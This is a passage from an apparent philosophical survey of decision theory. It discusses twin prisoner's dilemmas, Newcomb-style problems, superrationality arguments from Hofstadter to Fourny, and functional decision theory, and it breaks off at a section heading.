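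Causalists defend their reading mainly because it picks out what an agent controls. A dispute between Hedden and Gallow, who both read the conditionals this way, has made that reason clearer. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2022) holds that an agent should judge an act by what would probably happen if she performed it, and that this theory differs from CDT and improves on it. Gallow discusses one of Hedden's examples, in which you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw too, your rock will knock the other aside and break the window. Your throw would *cause* the breakage, but the window would break anyway, so you should save your energy.

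Hedden takes cases like this to show that causation is not what matters. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT never thought you should throw. The "causal" in the theory's name refers to *influence*, meaning whether the outcome depends on how you choose, and the window will break whatever you choose. On this account, CDT was a counterfactual theory from the start. Hedden's theory does not help Leslie support the traveller's claim about the double, because the counterfactuals it uses to rank acts do not backtrack.

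The exchange also gives Leslie no reason to change his mind. Gallow openly says that causalists want their theory to recommend two boxes and therefore need the non-backtracking reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate how their conditional works. But a stipulation cannot show that Rose ought to choose by that conditional. The case for holding the twin's act fixed comes down to the principle that only what an agent influences should count in her decision, and Leslie denies that principle.

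Philosophers disagree even about how much the reading matters. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can grant that the forecast would have been different and still rely on the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that Fischer's argument fails. If Fischer is right, Leslie could be wrong about what to do even with a correct account of what the double would have done.

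### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have an obvious retort to all this, which is that they have the money. Cooperating twins can say the same, with 2 each where defecting twins have 1. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines Eva, who follows EDT, and Casey, who follows CDT. They face Newcomb's problem every month and forget each round before the next. He sets out the argument in three lines:

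1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT end up richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not.

Wells words it this way to avoid begging the question. A simpler version, that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return, would already use EDT's formula for "expected return". For twins, the opening premise becomes that pairs of replicas who cooperate get more than pairs who defect.

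Nobody disputes that premise, but Lewis rejects the explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He says two-boxers never had the option of a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational and there was no million in the box when two-boxers chose.

Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor *could* reward irrationality. He decides, to his regret, that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make the choice that is irrational by the standards of EDT. Making that choice would be excellent evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The choice would then be both rational and irrational by the same standard, so there can be no such predictor. A follower of EDT may therefore end up poorer for choosing rationally but can never expect to, whereas a follower of CDT can expect it. Lewis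 calls the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its earlier beliefs.

Lewis's reply fits exact twins less well, because nobody in their game is rewarding irrationality. Each twin's gain comes from the other's choice, and the rules are the same for every pair. A causalist can still consistently say that each cooperator would have done better by defecting, and that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma already shows that two rational people can do worse than two irrational ones. But defection looks prudent among strangers partly because a cooperator might meet a defector and get nothing, a risk that exact twins do not run.

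Wells offers a different explanation of the wealth gap. In a game he calls Bluecomb, the opaque box contains a million dollars if an observer judged yesterday that the chooser has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets a million, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets a thousand. Blue is rich but forgoes a thousand dollars a month, and Green could not have done better. If Newcomb's predictor works by scanning for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, then Eva is rich for the same reason as Blue, and comparing her bank balance with Casey's does not show who chose well.

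To compare them fairly, Wells designs a problem that gives everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars or a bill for 4,000. You can take the box for nothing or pay 3,000 for it, and paying does not alter the contents. A predictor has forecast which you will do and controls a light:

- With a cheque in the box and a forecast that you will take it free, the light is on.
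- With a bill in the box and a forecast that you will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, another coin toss decides.

You may look at the light before you choose, or pay 2,000 dollars not to.

Assume that the predictor is perfect. If Eva sees the light on, paying for the box is a sure sign of the cheque and is worth 3,000 dollars to her, while taking it free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about 2,667. If she sees the light off, paying is worth about −3,667 and taking the box free is worth −4,000. So if she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees, and lose 2,000 dollars on average. She foresees this, so she pays 2,000 not to look, takes the box free and loses 1,000 on average. Casey looks, takes the box free and gains 1,000 on average. The coin gave both of them the same chances, so this time the followers of EDT have to explain why they end up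 poorer.

Exact twins do not have equal opportunities in Wells's sense, because he counts everything outside an agent's causal control as part of her circumstances, and for Rose that includes her twin's choice. If her twin cooperates, Rose chooses between 2 and 3, and if her twin defects, she chooses between 0 and 1. But her position differs from Green's. Green knows his eye colour before he chooses, and his choice is no evidence about it, which is why even EDT recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. Rose cannot work out which opportunity she has without working out what she herself will do. If she and her twin defect because they both follow CDT, her opportunity is poor because her twin reasoned exactly as CDT recommends that Rose reason, and it is a stretch to call that bad luck. Wells's reply still holds for anyone who accepts that control means causal influence, but that premise is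 hardest to take for granted in the case of twins.

Causalists can also give better advice before the game starts, when a follower of CDT may have good causal reasons to stop following it. Elga mentions the reply that anyone who expects to face such predictors would benefit from becoming a different sort of person. For example, CDT recommends that a program about to be copied rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both copies to cooperate. If the program waits until after the copying, CDT recommends defection.

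Elga's play contains a counterpart to the professor with the stun gun. A causalist professor works in a building full of electrical outlets, each rigged according to a prediction of whether he will touch it. If he is predicted to touch an outlet, it gives him a shock if he does and a slightly worse one if he doesn't. If he is predicted not to touch it, it plays a pleasant tune if he does and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better either way, so he touches every outlet he passes, and each one shocks him. The visitor touches none and never gets a shock. She thinks both professors are mad, but their situations have the same structure, and almost every decision theorist has to side with one of them. Elga suspects that the details mislead us in at least one case, perhaps because we can't help thinking that the outlets might be ordinary. His suspicion is a reason to doubt that vivid stories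 can settle the matter, as Leslie hopes.

### When the past and the laws fix the choice

Carlsmith's two programs have identical code and inputs, so they cannot choose differently, whereas in the cases so far a causalist could say that a mismatch between replicas is merely very unlikely. If both follow CDT, each still takes the thousand dollars instead of sending the other the million, so neither receives the million.

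CDT's advice looks stranger in the whiteboard case, where the two boards always match. Suppose each program wins a million dollars if the *other* board says "yes", and one dollar for writing "no" on its own board. CDT recommends "no", because writing "yes" has no effect on the other board and costs a dollar.

Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have devised problems that need no twin, because the laws of nature take the place of a predictor. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes two of them. In both, an agent is very confident that a deterministic theory *T* is true, and she can raise her hand or keep it down.

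**The bet on the past.** Let *H* be the claim that the universe began in one of the states which, according to *T*, lead to her raising her hand. She receives a million dollars if *H* is true, plus a thousand if she keeps her hand down. Under CDT, she should keep it down, since she cannot affect how the universe began. But if *T* is true, everyone who raises a hand gets a million and everyone who doesn't gets a thousand. This is Newcomb's problem, and a convinced two-boxer can accept CDT's verdict.

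Suppose an agent is offered a bet on the laws of nature. She wins a prize if she raises her hand now and *T* is true, or if she keeps it down and *T* is false. She is very confident of *T*, so she should surely raise her hand. But *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) explains that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, a different choice under deterministic laws would have meant either a broken law or a different distant past. CDT's recommendation depends on which of the two we suppose.

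Lewis's own theory holds the past fixed and allows a law to be broken. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 95 per cent sure of *T* and thinks that, if *T* is true, the past is equally likely to lead to either act. If she were to raise her hand, *T* would be true only if it is actually true and the past leads to her raising it, and the probability of that is 47.5 per cent. If she were to keep her hand down, *T* would be false if it was false all along (5 per cent) or if the past leads to her raising it (47.5 per cent), a total of 52.5 per cent. So according to CDT, she should bet against *T* even though she is 95 per cent sure it is true.

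She could keep the laws and let the past vary instead. She would then bet on *T*, as she should. But in the bet on the past, raising her hand would make it 95 per cent likely that the universe had begun in the state needed for her to win a million dollars, so under CDT she should raise it, which would make her a one-boxer.

Elga proved that no compromise avoids both results. He assumes that supposing an act gives no weight to impossible combinations, such as *T* and *H* both being true while her hand stays down. Supposing she raises her hand, let *a* be the probability that *T* is true, and *b* the probability that *T* is false and *H* is true. Supposing she keeps it down, let *c* be the probability that *T* is false and *H* is true, and *d* the probability that both are false.

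- To bet on the laws, she needs *a* > *c* + *d*.
- To keep her hand down in the bet on the past, however small the bonus, she needs *c* ≥ *a* + *b*.
- Together these give *c* ≥ *a* + *b* > *c* + *d* + *b*, which is impossible, because *b* and *d* are positive.

Fusco accepts the algebra but points out that it uses the same probabilities for both bets. Under CDT, an agent's beliefs can change as she makes up her mind, because leaning towards an act is evidence about what a predictor forecast. In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has forecast her choice and left 10 dollars in Hoboken if the forecast was staying, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if it was going. The woman begins 75 per cent confident that the forecast was staying. Staying then has an expected value of 7.50 dollars and going 3.75, so she leans towards staying, becomes surer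 that the money is in Hoboken, and stays.

Suppose she faces a Newcomb problem instead. She gets 20 dollars if the forecast was that she would stay, and another 5 dollars if she goes to Secaucus, whatever the forecast. CDT tells her to go, and as she travels she becomes sure that the forecast was that she would go. She began with the same beliefs in both problems, chose differently, and followed CDT each time. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of probabilities supports both choices at the moment of acting, which does not rule out an agent who starts from one set and makes both choices. If someone offers her both deals at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem in which neither option dominates, so CDT has no fixed answer for her to violate.

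This may show that CDT is consistent, but it doesn't help the two programs, which still take their thousand dollars each. The calculation also relies on the step that critics of CDT reject. It values going to Secaucus at 3.75 dollars by assuming a 75 per cent chance that the woman would arrive there after the predictor had forecast she would stay, although she trusts the predictor almost completely.

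Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, defends that step more directly. He observes that if we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of a choice, two things seem true: had you chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and the universe would have begun in the same way. An agent who accepts both can bet on the laws and still keep her hand down in the bet on the past. But she must then reason about an act together with laws and a past that jointly rule it out, which Elga's proof does not allow. By the same reasoning, a program can conclude that if it had sent the million, its copy would still have taken the thousand. This makes defecting against an exact copy at least coherent, but it does not settle whether it is wise to plan around an outcome that cannot happen. On that question, the causalist can only repeat that the program does not influence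 its copy's choice.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's examples support EDT. As the 2023 journal version summarises his account, which rule to follow depends on whether you believe that what you will do is determined by facts your decision does not affect. Carlsmith's programs know that their code and inputs determine what they do, so on Kment's account it seems they should follow EDT and send the million. Two people as alike as the programs could have reason to defect if they doubt that anything has already determined their choices.

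## Superrationality and arguments from symmetry

Rose may be able to be sure that Bill will choose as she does even if he isn't her twin. If the prisoner's dilemma has one rational answer and both players are rational, both will reach it, however little else they have in common. Some writers have concluded from this that rational players should cooperate.

According to Howard (1988) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport put this argument forward in 1966 but did not press it, and later favoured another solution. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous in two 1983 *Scientific American* columns, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He called the players it describes *superrational*, meaning that they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on without end.

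### A prisoner's dilemma by post

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If the moves differed, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore make $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would make $95. He told them not to consult anyone, and to try to make as much money as they could rather than to beat the others.

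Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors made 43 dollars each and the cooperators 15. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because nothing he did would affect anybody else. Martin Gardner said that the puzzle was like Newcomb's problem, and defected with regret. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports used the argument from symmetry. One had tossed a coin, another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it.

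Scott Buresh came closest. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. His prediction was right, but he defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators.

Hofstadter had hoped that everyone would cooperate, and later wished that his letter had stressed how rational the players were. The choices of twenty of his friends cannot show what ideal reasoners would do. But Buresh's case shows that someone can accurately infer from himself how others will behave without seeing any reason to cooperate.

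### From matching to cooperating

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reason recommends exactly one choice to players in this position.
2. Rose and Bill are both rational, so each will make that choice.
3. Each of them knows this.
4. So each knows that they will choose alike, and that they will either both cooperate or both defect.
5. Each prefers joint cooperation, which pays 2, to joint defection, which pays 1.
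6. So each should cooperate.

Steps 1 to 3 establish that Rose and Bill will choose alike. But to conclude that she should cooperate, Rose needs the stronger claim that whatever she chose, Bill would choose it too. Even if both players will do what reason recommends, it doesn't follow that Bill would do what reason forbids if Rose did.

If reason recommends defection, Rose and Bill both defect, because they are rational and know it. They get 1 each and wish they had both cooperated. Steps 1 to 5 are then all true, and step 6 is false. The orthodox view of the game also derives joint defection from the assumptions Hofstadter makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard game theory, like Hofstadter, assumes that the players are rational, know each other to be rational, and so on.

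Hofstadter compares his players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39. Neither influences the other, but the girl knows that if she has the right answer, the boy will have it too. If she first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what the boy has written without supposing that his answer has changed. This makes the comparison a good answer to people who accused Hofstadter of believing in telepathy. It is less helpful in showing that the players should cooperate, because although the children might both be happier if the answer were 49, that gives them no reason to think it is.

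Hofstadter remarks that a player's confidence in the others "holds whether you play C or D". He means this to support cooperation, but it also lets a player who accepts the dominance argument be confident that everyone else will defect. Howard points out that assuming the players are rational settles little until someone defines "rational". He avoids the problem by replacing the players with computer programs that can recognise exact copies of themselves.

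### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". In *Game Theory* (2007), he objects that Bill cannot be rational and also match Rose whatever she does, because one of his two choices is irrational and he will not make it even if she does.

This also makes it hard to see how cooperation could be rational. If it were, a rational Bill would cooperate even if Rose defected, so she could raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If defection is rational, neither player can gain by switching, because a player who cooperated alone would drop from 1 to 0. Joint defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

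Binmore also argues that the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently by definition, so if their choices are correlated, they are playing a different game. This is less persuasive, because two choices can be correlated even if neither affects the other. We could reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for players whose choices are uncorrelated, but Rose would still face the same payoffs and have to decide what to do.

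Binmore finds the same fallacy in the argument that people should vote because thousands of like-minded people will do as they do. Ten thousand votes may well swing an election, but those people will not stay at home because you did. Hofstadter, by contrast, lists not voting among his everyday examples of defection, along with wasting water in a drought.

### Whether a mismatch could be impossible

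*Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Bonanno, describes how Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green (1999) analyzed what it would take for each player to match the other's choice, whatever it was. Bicchieri and Green distinguish what a player thinks might happen from what the laws of nature allow to happen. If Rose knows that she and Bill are both rational, she can be certain that they will choose the same way. But the laws of nature still allow them to choose differently, and a causal theorist will say that she has to take those outcomes into account.

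To avoid this reply, a defender of symmetry would need a world in which the laws of nature prevent the players from choosing differently even though neither affects the other. Bicchieri and Green suggest that such a world is conceivable because quantum physics seems to supply a model. In the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen phenomenon, measurements on two separated particles give correlated results, although neither measurement appears to cause the other's result. Two agents linked in this way would have to make the same choice. Bicchieri and Green think this reading may be coherent but expect people to dispute it. The model fits Leslie's symmetric universe better than it fits Hofstadter's players, provided the symmetry in that universe is a law. Hofstadter's players share only their rationality, which does not place them under such a law.

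### What Hofstadter can reply

Binmore's objection supposes that Rose could defect while Bill still cooperated. That depends on why she defects. If her hand slips, Bill's choice is unaffected. But if she defects because she realises that a rational Bill would cooperate and that she could exploit him, Bill can reason the same way about her.

Hofstadter illustrates this with a story about two concerts on the same evening. You want to attend one and hope that your friend Jane, whose taste is exactly like yours, will attend the other and tell you about it. The closer her taste is to yours, the more you value her report, but the less likely she is to choose the other concert. Similarly, Rose can exploit Bill only if he reasons well enough to see the case for cooperating but not well enough to see the case for exploiting her.

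So Rose cannot expect to outwit Bill. But they might both follow the tempting thought and defect, so Hofstadter needs some reason for them to stop at cooperation. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, which deals with agents who may have copies, Armstrong (2017) describes "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how one agent's decision relates to another's that are true if the agents hold them. If Rose and Bill each believe that the other will choose as they do, both cooperate, and their beliefs are true. If each believes that the other will defect regardless, both defect, and their beliefs are also true. Both pairs of beliefs are stable, but the first gives them twice as much. Armstrong claims only that agents gain by following his theory, not that it is the ideal one.

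When Rose and Bill both cooperate, they learn that their choices matched but not what Bill would have done if Rose had defected, so that part of the belief is never tested.

Bonanno asks whether it is irrational for a player to believe that the other will match her choice. He defines a rational choice as one that is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By that standard, a player with this belief is rational to cooperate, so a critic has to find fault with the belief itself. The usual objection is that Rose treats a change in her choice as if it caused a change in Bill's. Bonanno replies that game theorists accept the same belief when an onlooker holds it. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the example of two players who may have attended the same business school. A third player who does not know what the school teaches can expect the two to act alike without knowing how they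 will act or supposing that either affects the other. Bonanno concludes that Rose's belief may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational. He also cites Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibria", which allow for such correlations by tracing them to a common cause.

But the onlooker only predicts the choices, whereas Rose has to make one, and that brings back the dispute between EDT and CDT. Premises about shared rationality do not settle that dispute, so the symmetry argument does not prove that rational players must cooperate. It shows only that players could hold beliefs that would lead them to cooperate and that nothing in the game would contradict.

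Those beliefs are also fragile. The logician Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, devised a game in which twenty former classmates sit alone, each in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets 100 dollars. If nobody pushes, everyone gets 1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, and was amazed that Wolf would. He then saw that a slight doubt could grow, because a player who wavers a little can infer that the others probably do too, which is a reason to waver more. Holding back is better only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10 per cent, so if they act independently, each must be at least 89 per cent likely to do so. Players who think they have a 12 per cent chance of pushing, and that the others are like them, should therefore push.

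### Common counterfactual belief of rationality

The game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass worked out what follows if players do not assume that the others' choices would stay the same if their own changed. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) explains their approach. Each player is rational, believes that everyone is rational, and would still believe this if she acted differently. Everyone also believes all of this about everyone else, and so on.

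Since the others' choices might vary with hers in any way at all, a player can reject an act only when the most it could pay is less than the least that some alternative could pay. Fourny gives an example with three acts, in which both players face these payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I play A** | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| **I play B** | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| **I play C** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

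C yields at most 3 and A yields at least 5, so both players reject C. Once C is eliminated, A yields at least 8 and B at most 7, so both players reject B and play A.

Fourny proves that in any symmetric game, the superrational outcome survives this process. Let *s* be the act that gives the highest payoff when everyone chooses it, and let *t* be any other act. The highest possible payoff from *s* is at least the payoff when everyone chooses *s*. That is at least the payoff when everyone chooses *t*, which is at least the lowest possible payoff from *t*. So no player ever has grounds to reject *s* in favor of *t*. Fourny also proves that the superrational outcome gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee by their own choice.

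In Rose's game, however, neither player can reject either move, because cooperating could yield 2, which is more than the 1 that defecting guarantees, and defecting could yield 3. Joint cooperation survives, but so do joint defection and the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Fourny's theorem shows that this kind of belief in rationality is compatible with superrational play, but not that it requires it.

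### Sharing a probability

Superrational players can also agree on a probability instead of an act. Suppose Rose and Bill each cooperate with the same probability *p*, and that each throws their own die. Each can then expect

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so randomising does not help them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in some prisoner's dilemmas both players do better by randomising than by always cooperating. This would happen here if the temptation to defect were larger. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, for example, each player would expect 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*². Superrational players would then cooperate with probability 3/4 and expect 2.125 each, slightly more than the 2 from always cooperating.

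Hofstadter invented a puzzle in which players need dice. A trillionaire named Platonia writes to twenty rational people who cannot communicate. Each may send a telegram, and if exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins anything, so they all lose if they all make the same choice. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen number comes up.

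With *N* players, each should enter with probability 1/*N*. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) derive this in *Superrational types* by maximising *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), the chance that a given player is the only one to enter. With twenty players, the chance that somebody wins is about 38 per cent, and each player's own chance is just under 2 per cent.

Players who lose the roll may wonder why they should not send a telegram anyway, since it would have a 38 per cent chance of winning a billion dollars if the others obey their dice. Hofstadter answers that anyone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. This does not give a selfish player a reason to keep to a decision, though it may be a fair account of what a decision is. After the throw, the player is back in the position of Rose facing a cooperative Bill.

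Hofstadter also offered his readers a real lottery whose prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. A reader could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He calculated that 10,000 superrational readers would each throw a die with about 6,667 faces to decide whether to enter, so that one or two entries would arrive. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry and fourteen asked for a googolplex, a number too long to write out, which reduced the prize to practically nothing.

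Choosing alike is not always good for the players. Tohmé and Viglizzo describe a symmetric game in which two people get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Superrational players who cannot randomise get nothing, and those who toss coins expect ½ each. Ordinary players who happen to settle on different acts get 1 each, and neither has a reason to change.

### Games without symmetry

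When the players' positions differ, it may be unclear what it means for them to choose alike. Suppose one person prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet, but both would rather go out together than apart. Each gets 2 for going together to their own favourite, 1 for going together to the other's, and 0 for going alone. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that this game has no superrational solution. One player wants them both to choose boxing and the other wants them both to choose ballet. Randomizing does not help, because they also disagree about the best shared probability of choosing boxing.

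That verdict depends on how we describe the options. If we call them "my favourite" and "your favourite" instead of "boxing" and "ballet", the players' positions are symmetric. Superrational players would then each toss a coin, for an expected payoff of 0.75, which is less than either would get by going along to the other's favourite. The assumption that they reason alike doesn't determine which description they should use.

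Tohmé and Viglizzo also ask what players would have to believe to play superrationally. Game theorists call a complete description of a player's beliefs a *type*. Players with superrational types expect the others to choose as they do, so they consider only matching outcomes. Tohmé and Viglizzo say that in general "only a limited view of the problem" can justify such play. They extend the idea to players whose types come from different sets by specifying which types count as equivalent. Their account clarifies what superrational players believe, but it includes the missing step of Hofstadter's argument among those beliefs instead of deriving it from the players' rationality.

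Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, replaces symmetry with a stronger assumption about what the players know. They are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, including worlds in which they act differently. His procedure eliminates outcomes rather than acts. It removes any outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee among the remaining outcomes, and repeats this until at most one is left. He calls the remaining outcome, if there is one, a *perfectly transparent equilibrium*.

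In Rose's game, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because each gives one of the players 0. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, so joint defection, which gives each player only 1, is also ruled out, leaving only joint cooperation.

The procedure also works on some games in which the players' positions differ, such as this one from Fourny's paper. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

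| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is bottom right, which gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. The row player can guarantee at least 5 by choosing the bottom row, and the column player can guarantee at least 3 by choosing the right column. Only three outcomes give both players at least these amounts: top left, bottom centre and bottom right. Among those three, the row player can guarantee at least 6 by choosing the top row, and the column player can guarantee at least 8 by choosing the left column. Only top left meets both of these new minimums, and it gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium does.

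Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, and that in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's answer. But some games have none. One is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. They get 0 each if they crash and 2 each if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the crash is eliminated. Driving straight on then appears to guarantee 3, and since no outcome gives both drivers 3, all the other outcomes are eliminated too. Under Hofstadter's rule, both drivers swerve.

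The argument depends mainly on the assumption of perfect prediction. Rose can count on getting 2 from cooperating only because the outcome in which she cooperates and Bill defects has already been eliminated. An orthodox theorist would accept that this outcome will not happen, but deny that Bill would therefore cooperate if Rose did. Fourny's players can draw that conclusion because he assumes they would predict each other correctly whatever they did.

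### Shared reason and shared nature

Superrationality and Leslie's quasi-causation both link agents who do not affect each other. Superrational players make the same choice because each finds the right answer, and they must know this about one another, whereas Leslie's replicas need only similar natures. Equally gullible twins can therefore be replicas without being superrational. Two ideal reasoners with nothing else in common could also count as replicas, since their rationality is itself a similarity.

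This affects how well each idea withstands Binmore's objection. A rational Bill would not follow Rose into an irrational choice, but a perfect replica would, because it shares her mistakes as well as her insights. So a shared nature gives better support than shared rationality to the claim that the other player would choose whatever Rose chose. The causalist can still ask why that should give Rose a reason to cooperate.

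In his second column, Hofstadter moved towards an argument from shared nature, writing that "to sample yourself is to sample the field". This is a claim about how similar ordinary people are, and the replies to his letter give it little support as a reason to cooperate, since his friends, whom he considered about equally bright, split fourteen to six.

Being too similar can also be a disadvantage. To win Platonia's prize, the players must follow the same policy but roll different numbers. If Leslie's traveller and double were the only two players, their dice would always show the same number, so both would enter or neither would, and they could never win.

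## Two agents, one decision procedure: functional decision theory

A perfect replica matches Rose because the same reasoning occurs in both. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) evaluates that reasoning instead of Rose's act. She should ask which conclusion of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where the procedure runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that the link between twins involves no causal influence but is more than a correlation.

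Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credit several predecessors, including Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), from which they take a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. They also credit Yudkowsky's own *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which argued that someone can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the lesion case. If a follower of CDT could make binding commitments in advance, she would gladly commit to taking one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, since this would not affect the lesion. Yudkowsky concluded that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to a decision. A causalist can reply that the difference is in what the agent can influence beforehand, and that this difference is gone by the time she chooses.

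### Two calculators

Heighn explains the link with two calculators that both show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must agree. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the calculators would agree even if they had different designs and no shared history, such as if two species at opposite ends of the universe had discovered arithmetic separately. In the kitten example, by contrast, the petting and the symptoms are correlated only because a parasite produces both.

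Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, so replacing the Paris calculator with a green one wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

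Each calculator's output depends on the sum, not on the other calculator. If a cosmic ray makes one show 5, the other still shows 4, just as a slip of Rose's hand would not change her twin's choice.

The comparison has the same weakness as Hofstadter's example of two schoolchildren who both divide 507 by 13, because nobody can choose the answer to an arithmetic problem. FDT's supporters reply that Rose's case is different because the function she computes is the one that selects her action. Its output depends on which option it ranks highest, and she computes it by deliberating.

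### The rule and the twin dilemma

Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give FDT a formula very like CDT's:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(F(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

F(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision procedure, given the agent's probabilities, P, and a graph, G, whose arrows show what depends on what. As in CDT, *do* marks an outside intervention. The slogan of FDT's followers is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A follower of CDT sets the act, while a follower of FDT sets the output of the procedure that leads to the act.

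Rose can apply this to the game with her perfect twin as follows.

1. She draws a graph with a node for F, one for her act, one for her twin's act and one for her payoff. Arrows run from F to both acts, and from both acts to the payoff.
2. She sets F to "cooperate". Both acts follow, and she gets 2.
3. She sets F to "defect". Both acts follow, and she gets 1.
4. Since 2 is more than 1, her procedure outputs "cooperate", and she cooperates.

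Under CDT, she could use the same graph but would intervene one step later, on her own act. That cuts the arrow from F to her act but leaves F unchanged, so her twin's act stays the same and defecting gives her 1 more. EDT gives the same figures as FDT here, but it also counts correlations that do not run through the procedure. A follower of FDT would pet the kitten, because no arrow leads from F to the parasite.

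Rose might become almost certain that F outputs "cooperate", and wonder whether she could then defect and collect 3. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same worry about Newcomb's problem. By their reasoning, to imagine defecting, Rose has to imagine F outputting "defect", and then her twin defects as well. In the dominance argument, the twin's act stays fixed while Rose's changes. They compare this to imagining that a sound calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. They think an appeal to dominance cannot settle which way of imagining alternatives is right, because each way has its own version of dominance.

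Levinstein and Soares use a case from Arif Ahmed to argue that ignoring the link is a mistake. Death meets you in Damascus and says he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already perfectly predicted whether you will stay or flee to Aleppo, and has chosen his city to match. You survive only if you go to the other city, and survival is worth $1,000 to you. Going to either city is free, but for $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, and let it decide where you go.

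Let *q* be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, fleeing is worth 1,000*q* and staying is worth 1,000(1 − *q*), so one of them is worth at least 500. The coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, so you should refuse it, although everyone who refuses it dies. Under FDT, Death's location changes with the output of your procedure, so staying and fleeing are worth nothing and you should buy the coin. This strongly supports taking the link into account, but it isn't evidence for FDT's explanation of the link, because you should also buy the coin under EDT.

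In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls FDT's advice in the twin dilemma "insane", though he grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He would build successful agents by making them follow CDT and care about other people. Twins who cared enough about each other would cooperate, but they would no longer be playing Rose's game, because its payoffs already include any concern she has for her twin.

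### What if a function had a different output?

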